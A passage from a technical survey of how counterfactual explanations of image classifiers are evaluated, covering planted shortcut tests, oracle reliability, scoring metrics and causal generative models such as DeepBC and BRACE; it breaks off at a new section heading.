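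These results depend on the oracle being right. Bex takes the correct label from the character, but DiVE's tests rely on a trained network. Rodríguez and colleagues checked their oracle for faces by asking 20 people whether the main attribute was present in the changed images. Their answers correlated only weakly with the oracle's, at 0.17 to 0.37 depending on the explainer. Judged by these answers, 41.9% of the best DiVE version's counterfactuals were non-trivial, slightly more than the 38.4% for xGEM+. The order was the same with the oracle.

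### What simple images leave untested

No test in this section combines a latent space learned from correlated data with a record of every attribute that changed. Bex records the changes but gives the explainers a disentangled latent space. DiVE's test uses a learned latent space but checks only whether two classifiers disagree. This gap is serious because the previous section identified entanglement as a major reason for unwanted changes. Researchers could close it by training the generator on Synbols images in which font and character are correlated, then using the known attributes to see which ones each explanation changed.

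The attributes are also unusually easy to separate. Any character can appear in any font, and the square and its background occupy different pixels, whereas a smile changes the same skin that shows a person's age. Changing the causal attribute in these datasets also has no natural effect on the spurious one. If it did, as when an object's shape determines its size, an explanation that changed both could be correct about the world, but these scores don't account for that.

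Bex's label is also odd because even-numbered characters share no visible property, so an image can't gradually become more "even" the way a face can gradually begin to smile. A latent search that follows the classifier's gradient may have more trouble with this label than with a smile, which may explain part of the gap between the explainers and the informed search.

Finally, the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew where to look. Someone using an explainer on a real classifier has to notice the shortcut in the images. DiVE's font changes are easy to detect in a list of seven attributes, but a person comparing two slightly different letters may not realise that the font is what matters.

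## What do tests on real images show?

Researchers who use real images usually track only one or two attributes. They choose an attribute that doesn't determine the label and make it correlate with the label in the training data. Some do this by adding a mark to the pictures, such as a copyright tag, and others by selecting which pictures to include. For one test in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the training set included only photographs of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The researchers then train a classifier on the data, generate explanations, and check, usually with an oracle, how often the chosen attribute changes.

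The better experiments also train a control classifier on data without the correlation. If the explanations for both classifiers change the attribute equally often, a shortcut is probably not the reason for the changes.

Planted correlations imitate real ones. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers in chest X-rays. The markers differed between hospitals, and hospitals with certain markers had more pneumonia patients.

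### Smiles and gender

In 2020, Singla and colleagues devised an influential test of this kind for their method, Progressive Exaggeration (PE). PE trains a GAN to take an image and a desired change in the classifier's output, and return an image that should produce that change. Rodríguez and colleagues later repeated the test with PE, DiVE and xGEM+.

The biased smile classifier learned from CelebA photographs in which the men smile and the women don't. The unbiased one learned from photographs without this correlation. An oracle with perfect accuracy on gender then judged whether each explanation had changed the person's gender:

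| Classifier and target label | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, "smiling" | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, "not smiling" | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

The last column comes from the classifiers alone, without any explanations. Rodríguez and colleagues compared each classifier's accuracy on smiling men with its accuracy on smiling women. If a classifier recognised 95% of smiling men but only 20% of smiling women, for example, the measured bias would be 75%. They did the same for people who weren't smiling. (Their supplement says that they averaged the two differences, but the paper lists a separate figure for each target label.)

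The explanations understated the large bias and overstated the small one, so someone who only counted gender changes would underestimate how much gender mattered to the biased classifier and might wrongly suspect the unbiased one of relying on gender.

DiVE changed gender more often when explaining the biased classifier than the unbiased control (22% of explanations against 10% for the target "smiling", and 36% against 7% for "not smiling"). DiVE used the same kind of autoencoder for both classifiers and didn't train it on the biased data, so the difference probably comes from the classifier. For PE and the target "smiling", the difference was smaller, at 12% against 7%. It is also harder to interpret, because PE trains its generator on the same data as the classifier.

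The gender changes for the unbiased classifier may come from a generator that links smiling to gender, or from errors by the oracle, which can classify photographs perfectly and still misclassify generated faces. If it misclassified the gender of 5% of generated faces, the measured rate of gender change would be about 5% even if no face had changed gender.

The understatement is harder to judge, because a faithful explainer wouldn't necessarily change gender at a rate equal to the measured bias. If a classifier uses only gender, its measured bias is 100% and every meaningful flip has to change gender, and if it ignores gender, both figures should be near zero. But suppose a classifier labels men "smiling" unless they frown, and women "smiling" only if they grin broadly. Its measured bias would be large, yet changing the mouth alone could flip the label of any face. An explainer that changed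 only mouths would be correct about this classifier, but it wouldn't show viewers that the classifier treats men and women differently.

Singla and colleagues used a simpler standard, under which gender should change as often as possible for the biased classifier and as rarely as possible for the unbiased one. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a classifier trained on biased data may rely only partly on the shortcut, so an explainer could change gender too often. They prefer the explainer whose rate of gender change is closest to the measured bias. For the biased classifier, that is xGEM+ when the target is "smiling" and DiVE when it is "not smiling". They add that xGEM+ often fails to preserve the person's identity.

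The xGEM+ results for the biased classifier and the target "smiling" are puzzling. The oracle classified 94% of the explanations as male, but gender had changed in only 29%, so at least 65% of the original faces must have been male. Yet the classifier had labeled these original faces "not smiling", and with its bias, most faces given that label should be women. The discrepancy may arise because the paper and its supplement describe the male and female percentages differently.

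### Explanations that change something other than age

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a classifier for the attribute "young", trained on CelebA without a planted correlation. An explanation again counted as non-trivial if it flipped the classifier's label but not the oracle's.

| Explainer | Non-trivial explanations | Attributes changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| PE | 5.1% | 3.7 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6% | 6.9 |
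| xGEM+ with DiVE's disentangling training | 34.6% | 6.7 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, dimensions in blocks by influence | 43.0% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, dimensions grouped by joint influence | 51.1% | 4.6 |

Disentangling training alone raised xGEM+'s share by 16 percentage points but barely reduced the number of attributes changed. PE changed the fewest attributes and nearly always changed age, so it ranks last by DiVE's standard but would rank first by the causal standard.

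Nobody measured how much this classifier relied on anything besides age, so the 51% could include any mix of real shortcuts, adversarial changes and oracle mistakes.

A later example shows the same difficulty in individual images. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), when the diffusion-based method ACE turned young faces into old ones, it gave some women dark patches on the chin. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in CelebA and treats them as a defect. They are a defect if the diffusion model produced them on its own, but they are a correct and useful explanation if the classifier uses dark chins to predict age. Testing ACE on an age classifier trained without the correlation would help distinguish these possibilities.

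### How far to trust the oracle

The oracle in DiVE's tests started as a network trained on VGGFace2, a large face-recognition dataset. Rodríguez and colleagues chose it because it had learned a different task from an order of magnitude more data, so it was less likely to share the classifier's biases. However, learning to recognise faces doesn't teach a network which faces count as "young". Jeanneret and colleagues, who built their own oracle by fine-tuning a VGGFace2 network on CelebA, warn that this approach assumes CelebA's attributes are not entangled, an assumption they found "can be largely erroneous".

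If the classifier and the oracle share a bias, the test misses the explanations that matter most, the ones that reveal that bias. Suppose both have learned to associate makeup with youth. An explanation that only adds makeup flips both labels, so the test counts it as a change of age and records a trivial explanation instead of a shortcut.

Velazquez and colleagues criticised CelebA for its gaps and subjective labels, which add to the problem. An oracle trained on CelebA learns the annotators' opinions about who is "young", for example.

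Jeanneret and colleagues also consider the smile and gender test extreme, since correlations in real data are rarely complete. They say another common score, the average number of attributes changed, gives a false sense of evaluating counterfactuals correctly. An explainer that changes only the smile scores well even if the classifier also relies on makeup.

Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares correlations before and after the explanations. For every pair of images, the oracle's outputs show how much the two differ in the target attribute $q$ and in another attribute $a$. Let $c^{q,a}$ be the correlation between these differences. In the version that *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* gives, the score is

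$$\mathrm{CD}_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\left|c^{q,a}(x^{CF})-c^{q,a}(x^{F})\right|$$

where $x^{F}$ stands for the originals and $x^{CF}$ for the counterfactuals. A low score counts as good. It is zero if smiles and makeup, say, are as strongly correlated in the explanations as in the photographs. But a generator that ties makeup to smiles can achieve this whether or not the classifier uses makeup. The score also depends on an oracle, so it doesn't remove the original problem.

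*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) uses many classifiers in place of a single oracle. It generates a counterfactual for a base classifier $f_b$, passes the result to a classifier $f_1$ of another attribute, and computes the relative change:

$$\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)}$$

If the smile classifier's output rises by 0.5 and a lipstick classifier's output rises by 0.2, the relative change is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The paper uses this measure instead of an ordinary correlation, which sometimes gave false alarms when the second output had barely changed. A relative change of 0.4 could occur because the smile classifier relies on lipstick, the generator adds lipstick to smiling faces, or the lipstick classifier responds to the smile itself.

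Rodríguez and colleagues' human evaluation partly addresses these doubts by comparing the oracle's answers with those of 20 people. The answers correlated only weakly, but the correlations were statistically significant and the sample was difficult. It began with 160 photographs, and the oracle was close to undecided on half of them, with a confidence of 0.4 or 0.6.

DiVE's lead was also smaller when people judged the explanations. The best version's share of non-trivial explanations was only 3.5 percentage points above xGEM+'s, and plain DiVE did no better than a version that blocks random dimensions. In the "young" test, which used the oracle instead, the best version led xGEM+ by 32.5 points. The two tests covered different attributes, so the comparison is rough, but the oracle may have exaggerated the differences between the methods.

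### A black dot on chest X-rays

An artificial mark makes the oracle's task much easier. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, placed a black dot with a radius of nine pixels at the centre of many chest X-rays. They write that 90% of the images of pneumonia patients received one, but their counts for the four subgroups give 78%:

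| | With dot | Without dot |
|---|---|---|
| **Sick** | 5,413 | 1,526 |
| **Healthy** | 883 | 7,968 |

One classifier was trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error, and another with Group-DRO, which considers each subgroup's error separately. The Group-DRO classifier did better on sick patients without a dot and healthy patients with one, which shows that it relied less on the dot.

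Kumar and colleagues don't search a latent space. They train a pair of networks, one to turn sick images into healthy ones and the other to do the reverse, while the frozen classifier checks that the label changes. To score the explanations, they train a separate network $d$ to detect the dot and compute

$$\mathrm{SCLS}=|d(x)-d(x_{cf})|$$

This "spurious correlation latching score" is near 1 if the dot appears or disappears and near 0 if the dot doesn't change. In a second dataset, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the spurious attribute was a medical device already visible in the image, such as a pacemaker.

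| | Dot, ordinary training | Dot, Group-DRO | Device, ordinary training | Device, Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the artifact (SCLS) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Similarity to the original (%) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

The explanations for the ordinary classifier removed the dot from sick patients' images, and those for the Group-DRO classifier changed the lungs. The usual measures of validity and proximity didn't capture this difference.

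This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations of real images can reflect the classifier's shortcut and not just the data. Both generators learned from the same images, and both had to produce "healthy" images that resembled real ones, most of which have no dot. If that requirement had been enough to remove the dots, the Group-DRO explanations would have removed them too. The remaining 0.12 may be partly due to this requirement.

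The detector was perfect for the dots (an AUC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance) but less reliable for the medical devices (0.82), so the scores for the devices are less certain. The score also misses some changes. In one healthy patient's image that already had a dot, the explanation for the ordinary classifier made the dot bigger. This clearly shows the shortcut, but a detector that only measures whether a dot is present would give nearly the same output before and after.

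### Copyright tags and hospitals

Whereas Kumar and colleagues compared classifiers, Bender and colleagues kept the biased classifier fixed and compared explainers in two settings. In the first, a copyright tag in the corner of CelebA photographs correlates with smiling. The researchers know where the tag is, so they can measure changes to it directly. The second uses microscope images of lymph node tissue from Camelyon17, selected so that all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour. Here the researchers instead use an oracle trained on the full dataset, which doesn't have this correlation.

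| Explainer | Tag: labels flipped | Tag: flips that transfer | Tag: dominant rate | Hospital: labels flipped | Hospital: flips that transfer | Hospital: dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% |

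A flip transfers if it also works on a second network trained to imitate the classifier. The dominant rate is how often the explanations change the attribute with more influence on the classifier, divided by how often that attribute outweighs the other one, so 100% is ideal. Because this attribute can be causal or spurious, the rate measures whether the explanations are correct about the classifier, not whether they change the true label.

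SCE does much better than the other methods on the tagged faces. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all images with a flip that transfers, which is 94% for SCE, 19% for ACE, 11% for DiME and 9% for FastDiME. The gap is much smaller on the tissue images, at 53% for SCE and 47% for FastDiME. SCE's advantage also shrank when Bender and colleagues replaced the smile classifier with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The shares were then about 42% for SCE and 32% for ACE.

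A high dominant rate means little if most of the flips are adversarial. FastDiME has the highest rate on the tagged faces, but only about one in seven of its flips transferred. Noise spread over the face can look like a change to it without showing anything a person could interpret.

Bender and colleagues also found a shortcut they hadn't planted. For a blond-hair classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs, SCE produced two kinds of explanation. One darkened the hair, and the other changed features associated with gender, for example by adding a beard.

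### Newer tests give different scores

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from October 2026, repeats the hospital test and plants a correlation between blond hair and gender. It compares ACE, DiME, FastDiME and SCE with two faster methods. DAE, a diffusion autoencoder, moves the latent code straight across the classifier's boundary. The paper's own method, DiDAE, encodes the image with a large pretrained vision model, changes one coordinate at a time, and generates the edited image with a diffusion model.

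DAE behaves much like the latent search in the two-attribute example, since a single edit changes hair colour, gender and makeup together. About 95% of the edits that flipped the blond-hair classifier's prediction also flipped a second network's, so checking for transfer didn't reveal that the edits were mixing attributes.

DiDAE's edits usually change either the hair or the gender. The biased classifier uses both, so after an edit to one, the other still supports the old label, and the label flips about half the time. DiDAE produced transferable flips for 59% of the faces, compared with 97% for SCE. A failed flip of this kind shows that the changed attribute wasn't enough by itself to change the label.

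The paper replaces the dominant rate with a similar score called unbiasedness:

$$r=\frac{1}{\nu}\,P\left(|\Delta|_{\text{dominant}}\ge|\Delta|_{\text{other}}\right),\qquad \text{unbiasedness}=e^{-|\ln r|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change the oracle measures in each attribute, and $\nu$ is how often the classifier follows the dominant attribute when the two conflict. Suppose a classifier follows gender in 80% of such cases. If gender changes at least as much as hair in 60% of explanations, $r$ and the score are both 0.75. If it does so in every explanation, $r$ is 1.25 and the score is 0.8, because changing gender too often also lowers the score.

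On the blond-hair test, SCE scored 78%, DiDAE 72%, DiME 49%, FastDiME 34% and DAE 24%. FastDiME's score varied so much between runs that its standard deviation was as large as its average. The hospital scores are hard to reconcile with those from 2025:

| Explainer | Dominant rate, 2025 | Unbiasedness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 12.8% | 93.9% |
| DiME | 2.1% | 43.6% |
| FastDiME | 64.5% | 42.2% |
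| SCE | 64.8% | 76.4% |

ACE moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top between the two papers. The penalty for changing the dominant attribute too often can't explain this, since it only lowers scores. The explanations were probably similar, because retraining the classifier on them had almost the same effect in both papers: a modest improvement for ACE, a larger one for SCE and a slight loss for DiME. The oracle did change, and the newer one is a pathology model fine-tuned on data in which diagnosis and hospital are balanced. If a new oracle can reorder the explainers this much, a ranking based on one oracle isn't very reliable.

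The 2026 paper's oracle for faces was trained on the same CelebA annotations used to learn DiDAE's coordinates, which favours DiDAE. The researchers acknowledge this, but found no independent model reliable enough to replace the oracle. On the tissue images, where DiDAE's coordinates don't come from labels, its unbiasedness was only 57%, lower than that of ACE, DAE and SCE.

A method can also score well by making changes that mean nothing to a person. A pattern that fools every network trained on similar data would transfer to the second network, and it might fool the oracle too. The paper therefore shows unfiltered results for 16 randomly chosen faces. SCE reliably flipped the classifier's prediction but often painted masks or textures that no longer looked like a face, which makes its near-perfect transfer rates less impressive. Sidney Bender, who led the work on SCE, also co-wrote the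 newer paper.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Two recent results come closer to practical use. *SCE-LITE-HQ* explains a blond-hair classifier at a resolution of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and some of its explanations change eye colour along with hair colour. The paper presents blue eyes as a confounding attribute that FastDiME missed at low resolution. But the pictures come from a general-purpose image generator, which was presumably trained on many pictures of blond people with blue eyes and could have added blue eyes even if the classifier doesn't use them. Changing only the eye colour and running the classifier again would show whether it does.

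DiDAE has a procedure that builds in a check of this kind:

1. Fit a simple imitation of the classifier to the vision model's coordinates, and keep the few coordinates that matter to it.
2. For each image, change one of these coordinates as far as the data allow. If the imitation predicts a flip, draw the new picture.
3. Run the real classifier on the picture, and encode the picture again to confirm that the intended coordinate moved in the right direction.
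4. Rank the coordinates by the number of flips that pass both checks.

For the classifier trained on selected photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, the water-jet coordinate ranked first. The imitation predicted 444 flips, but the real classifier changed its label in only 109 cases, and 92 passed both checks. Another coordinate had 309 predicted flips, of which only 4 passed. Predictions made in the latent space alone can be badly wrong. But finding the water jet was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had used the same coordinate to select the training photographs.

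They also ran the procedure on a classifier trained on unselected ImageNet photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. The car's body ranked first, followed by rail tracks and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

A list of verified flips overstates the evidence for the tracks, because the tracks were not the only thing that changed. The edits often rearranged the whole scene, and some left no train car in the picture. The second check confirms that a coordinate moved but doesn't test whether everything else stayed the same. The paper's first author decided which directions were spurious by looking at the pictures.

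## Does building in a causal model solve the problem?

DiDAE often could not change the railway tracks without changing the rest of the scene. A generator with a built-in causal model offers more control because it takes the attributes as separate inputs and has an explicit rule for how each one affects the others. But someone has to supply the causal graph, which determines whether a correlated attribute should change.

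### Three steps to a counterfactual image

A *deep structural causal model* is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker developed the approach for images in 2020. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each variable has its own network. Normalizing flows compute the attributes from their causes and noise, and an autoencoder or GAN generates the image from the attributes and further noise.

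Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with adjustable strokes, makes a convenient example because its true equations are known. Stroke thickness $T$ affects brightness, or intensity, $I$. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, give the equations as

$$T = 0.5 + U_T,\qquad I = 191\,\sigma(0.5\,U_I + 2T - 5) + 64$$

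where $U_T$ and $U_I$ are noise and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose that a digit has thickness 2 and intensity 159.5, and we want to know how it would look with thickness 3.

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise behind this digit. The thickness gives $U_T=1.5$. The intensity requires $\sigma$ to equal 0.5, so $0.5\,U_I+4-5=0$ and $U_I=2$. The digit is unusually bright for its thickness. An encoder also infers a code for everything else in the image, such as the handwriting style.
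2. *Action*: set $T=3$ and ignore the equation for $T$.
3. *Prediction*: recompute whatever depends on thickness. The intensity becomes $191\,\sigma(2)+64\approx 232$. The image network then draws a digit with this thickness and intensity in the original style.

Without the first step, we would have to use the average noise, $U_I=0$, and the intensity would be 204. That is the intensity of a typical digit of thickness 3, not of this digit with thicker strokes. If we instead set the intensity to 232, the thickness remains 2, because no arrow leads from intensity to thickness.

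In practice the networks have to learn the equations from labelled images. Melistas and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method: the graph is known, no hidden variable influences more than one modelled variable, and each equation can be inverted to recover its noise.

### The verdict depends on the graph

Let the smile $c$ and the watermark $s$ again have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With normally distributed noise, three different causal models produce exactly the same data:

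- The smile causes the watermark, because the agency marks the pictures of people who smile: $s=0.9c+\text{noise}$.
- The watermark causes the smile, because the agency decides beforehand which pictures to mark and asks those sitters to smile: $c=0.9s+\text{noise}$.
- The agency $k$ is a common cause of both: $c=\sqrt{0.9}\,k+\text{noise}$ and $s=\sqrt{0.9}\,k+\text{noise}$.

Suppose a face with smile $c=0$ and watermark $s=0.2$ has its smile set to 1. If the smile causes the watermark, the noise contributes 0.2 and the watermark rises to 1.1. In the other two models, the watermark stays at 0.2. The latent search for classifier A, which uses only the smile, raised the watermark by 0.9 for every unit of smile. That is the correct causal counterfactual if the smile causes the watermark, but a mistake in the other two models. More photographs of the same kind would not help us choose between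 the three models.

Even a correct causal graph doesn't show which attributes a classifier uses. Classifier B responds only to the watermark. If the smile causes the watermark, setting the smile to 1 raises B's score by 0.9. Smiling does raise B's score in this world, but a viewer could easily conclude that B responds to the mouth itself.

To rule that out, we have to raise the smile while holding the watermark fixed. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) calls this a partial intervention. B's score then doesn't change. A deep structural causal model can generate both images because its image network takes the smile and watermark as separate inputs. This is probably its greatest advantage over an ordinary latent search, and it depends more on having both attributes as inputs than on the direction of the arrows.

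### Backtracking keeps the causal laws

An intervention can produce images that are rare in the data. For example, setting the intensity of the thin digit to 232 gives thin, very bright strokes. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps every equation unchanged and instead changes the background conditions to ones that would have led to the new value.

For the same digit, the argument of $\sigma$ has to rise by 2, through $U_T$, $U_I$ or both. If we penalise squared changes to the two noise terms equally, the total penalty is smallest when $U_T$ rises by 0.94 and $U_I$ by 0.24, so the strokes thicken from 2 to 2.94. With a penalty on $U_T$ a hundred times as large, they thicken by only 0.14, and the result is close to the intervention. The user has to choose these penalties, because the data don't determine them.

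Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals, or DeepBC, is Kladny and colleagues' version for images. It solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \sum_i d_i(u_i',u_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad x'_S=x^*_S$$

where $u_i$ and $u_i'$ are the noise terms before and after the change, $d_i$ is the penalty on each, and $x^*_S$ contains the values that the user requests. An ordinary latent search is a special case in which the latent code is the only noise term and the user requests a value for the classifier's output.

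For the smile and the watermark, backtracking behaves like the latent search. With standard normal noise and equal penalties, raising the smile by 1 raises the watermark by 0.9 in all three causal models. In the common-cause model, the lowest-penalty way to get a broader smile is partly to change the agency, which also makes the watermark bolder. This is consistent with what Kladny and colleagues suspect, that latent searches may follow causal laws without being given them under some conditions, one of which is a distance that treats all latent directions alike.

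Backtracking is therefore a reasonable way to find out what else would probably have been different about a smiling person's photograph, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a classifier uses the watermark, because it is designed to preserve the correlation that makes this hard to see.

### DeepBC on photographs of faces

Kladny and colleagues tested DeepBC on CelebA with four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. In their graph, age and gender affect beards and baldness, and all four affect the image. They asked about the person, such as what would have been different if this woman had a beard, rather than why a classifier had given a particular label.

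One test was to add a beard to a photograph of an elderly woman. A version of DeepBC that could alter only two noise terms changed her gender and kept her age. It also made her balder, because the model had learned that old men are often bald. A non-causal explainer, which predicted each attribute from the other three, also changed her gender but left her baldness unchanged. With the wrong causal graph, DeepBC changed her age, gender, beard and baldness.

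The researchers then compared the methods on 500 random requests. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in noise terms | Implausibility of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-causal explainer on the attributes | 0.879 | 1.080 | 0.984 |
| Latent search with an ordinary autoencoder | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.345 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC | 0.451 | 0.310 | 0.301 |
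| DeepBC with a wrong graph | 0.545 | 0.400 | 0.311 |

Kladny and colleagues measure causal compliance by the change in noise terms, reasoning that unnecessary changes suggest a method has not preserved the causal laws. DeepBC does best on this measure, but the comparison favours it because the score measures much the same thing that DeepBC minimises and relies on equations learned with the graph that DeepBC assumes. The latent search was also at a disadvantage because it returned only an image, so classifiers had to estimate its attributes, whereas the other methods supplied the attribute values directly.

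The score is not very sensitive to a wrong graph either. The table uses absolute differences, but with squared differences, DeepBC scored 0.498 with the assumed graph and 0.504 with the wrong one. The scores for individual requests had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a developer who had chosen the wrong graph might not notice from these figures.

### BRACE: backtracking from a classifier's decision

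Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, do apply backtracking to a classifier's output. Their method, BRACE, penalises changes to the input $x$ as well as to the noise $u$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d_X(x,x')+\lambda\,d_U(u,u')\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x')=y'$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $y'$ is the desired label. With $\lambda=0$ this is Wachter and colleagues' original method, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches DeepBC. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that if the equations are invertible, backtracking can reproduce any interventional counterfactual, because some setting of the noise would have produced the same values.

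They tested BRACE on the German Credit data, using a simple linear causal model in which gender and age affect the loan amount and the loan amount affects the repayment period. The classifier had labelled a 24-year-old woman as high-risk, and each method looked for a change that would make her low-risk:

| Method | Age | Loan | Months to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 |
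| Wachter and colleagues' method | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| BRACE ($\lambda=1.2$) | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer BRACE's answer as advice because it raises the monthly payment by 25% instead of 46%. It is less clear as an explanation of the classifier. Cutting the loan by $572 allowed a repayment period only half a month longer, so the loan amount seems to have had little influence on the decision. BRACE apparently reduced it mainly because the causal model links smaller loans to shorter periods. The causal term added a change that the classifier hardly required, much as a generator might add a watermark. The paper doesn't test BRACE on images.

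### Causal generators as explainers of image classifiers

In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) use causal generators to explain a digit classifier on Morpho-MNIST. They infer an image's style code and search over the generator's input attributes, not over the code. To turn a four into a nine, they blend the generator's internal representations of the two digits and search for a blend that the classifier labels "nine". One version of the search follows the classifier's gradient, and another tries 100 blends in order.

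They compared these explanations with those of OmnixAI, an open-source toolkit that searches without a causal generator. The main score, IM1, is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target digit divided by that of an autoencoder trained on the original digit, so a score below 1 means the picture looks more like the target. The gradient version scored 0.65, the version without gradients scored 1.11 or 1.24 depending on the generator, and OmnixAI's two methods scored 1.54 and 2.89.

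This shows that searching a good generator's inputs gives more recognisable digits. It provides little evidence about whether a causal graph helps, because the search changed only the digit and held thickness, intensity and slant fixed. A generator that took the same labels but did not model causal links between them should do about as well. The search also could not have revealed whether the classifier relied on thickness.

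Another part of the study gives better evidence of which attributes the classifier uses. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues generated several images with the same attributes but different style codes, averaged the classifier's outputs, and estimated how much each attribute contributed to the average. Slant and thickness contributed most, and intensity contributed little. They also found a case where it helps to hold the other attributes fixed. When they thickened the strokes, the classifier needed a smaller part of the digit to recognise it. But thicker strokes are also brighter in this dataset, and raising the intensity alone had the same effect, so they attributed the result to intensity.

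### Generating images from confounded data

A generator trained on correlated attributes must still learn to draw the rare combinations. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, propose a method called CONIC for attributes that share a confounder but don't cause one another. Suppose that almost all sevens in the training set are red. CONIC works as follows:

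1. Collect the red sevens and the few red digits that are not sevens.
2. Train a pair of networks to translate between the two groups. Two further networks check that the digit changes and the colour does not.
3. Apply the translation to digits of other colours, for example to turn a green nine into a green seven.
4. Add the new images to the training set, where they weaken the correlation between sevens and red.

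Reddy and colleagues judged the images by training a classifier on them and testing it on data without the correlation. On three coloured or textured versions of MNIST, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, from 43% to 92% and from 28% to 78%. On CelebA, where few men are blond, accuracy for blond men rose from 71% to 80% after the researchers added 10,000 generated pictures of them.

These gains are large, but the classifier had an extra training loss, so the new images may account for only part of the improvement. More importantly, a classifier can improve even if the images contain some unwanted changes. Nobody measured how often the translation altered the colour along with the digit, which is what matters for an explanation.

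### Three tests that a causal generator should pass

Researchers usually have no correct counterfactual to compare with, because nobody can photograph the same person in a world where only the smile differs. Monteiro and colleagues instead test properties that every causal model must have. Let $f(x,a,a^*)$ be the image produced by changing the attributes of image $x$ from $a$ to $a^*$.

- Composition: changing nothing leaves the image as it was, so $f(x,a,a)=x$.
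- Effectiveness: the new picture has the requested attributes.
- Reversibility: changing the attributes and then changing them back restores the original, provided that the equations are invertible.

A generator has to do well on all three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility but is useless. The tests also don't suit every generator. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition because it is ill-defined for diffusion models that use guidance to strengthen the effect of the requested attributes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter measure of composition, which checks that the final image doesn't depend on the sequence of changes that produced it. The paper also mentions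 a separate test that compares making several changes one at a time with making them all at once.

Monteiro and colleagues used effectiveness to test for entanglement. They coloured MNIST digits so that each digit usually had its own hue, trained generators on them, and asked for a new digit in the old hue. The digit causes the hue in this dataset, so an ordinary intervention should change both, but the test used partial interventions. The results for one of their autoencoders were:

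| Training data | Resampled | New digit correct | Error in hue (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and hue unrelated | No | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| Correlated, some combinations missing | No | 97.1% | 10.7 |
| Correlated, some combinations missing | Yes | 96.9% | 6.4 |
| Correlated, 1% of digits with a random hue | No | 96.6% | 8.5 |
| Correlated, 1% of digits with a random hue | Yes | 99.1% | 2.3 |

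The generator nearly always drew the requested digit, but when digit and hue were correlated in the training data, it often changed the hue too, even though the two were separate inputs. Resampling the training images to make digit and hue independent nearly solved the problem if every combination occurred at least occasionally, but it could not make up for missing combinations. For the smile classifier, a few smiling faces with faint watermarks could therefore be very useful.

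The tests on photographs also show a trade-off between reproducing the face and making the requested change. Monteiro and colleagues trained a hierarchical autoencoder, which has latent codes at several levels of detail, to add or remove smiles on CelebA faces. When they inferred all 42 latent variables from the original photograph, the generator reproduced the face well but changed the smile less reliably, scoring 0.85 out of 1. When they inferred only eight, the score rose to 0.93, but the reconstruction error was almost six times as large. If the inferred variables already describe the whole photograph, the generator gains little from using the requested attribute. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) also warns that a generator can learn to ignore its attributes.

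### The 2024 benchmark

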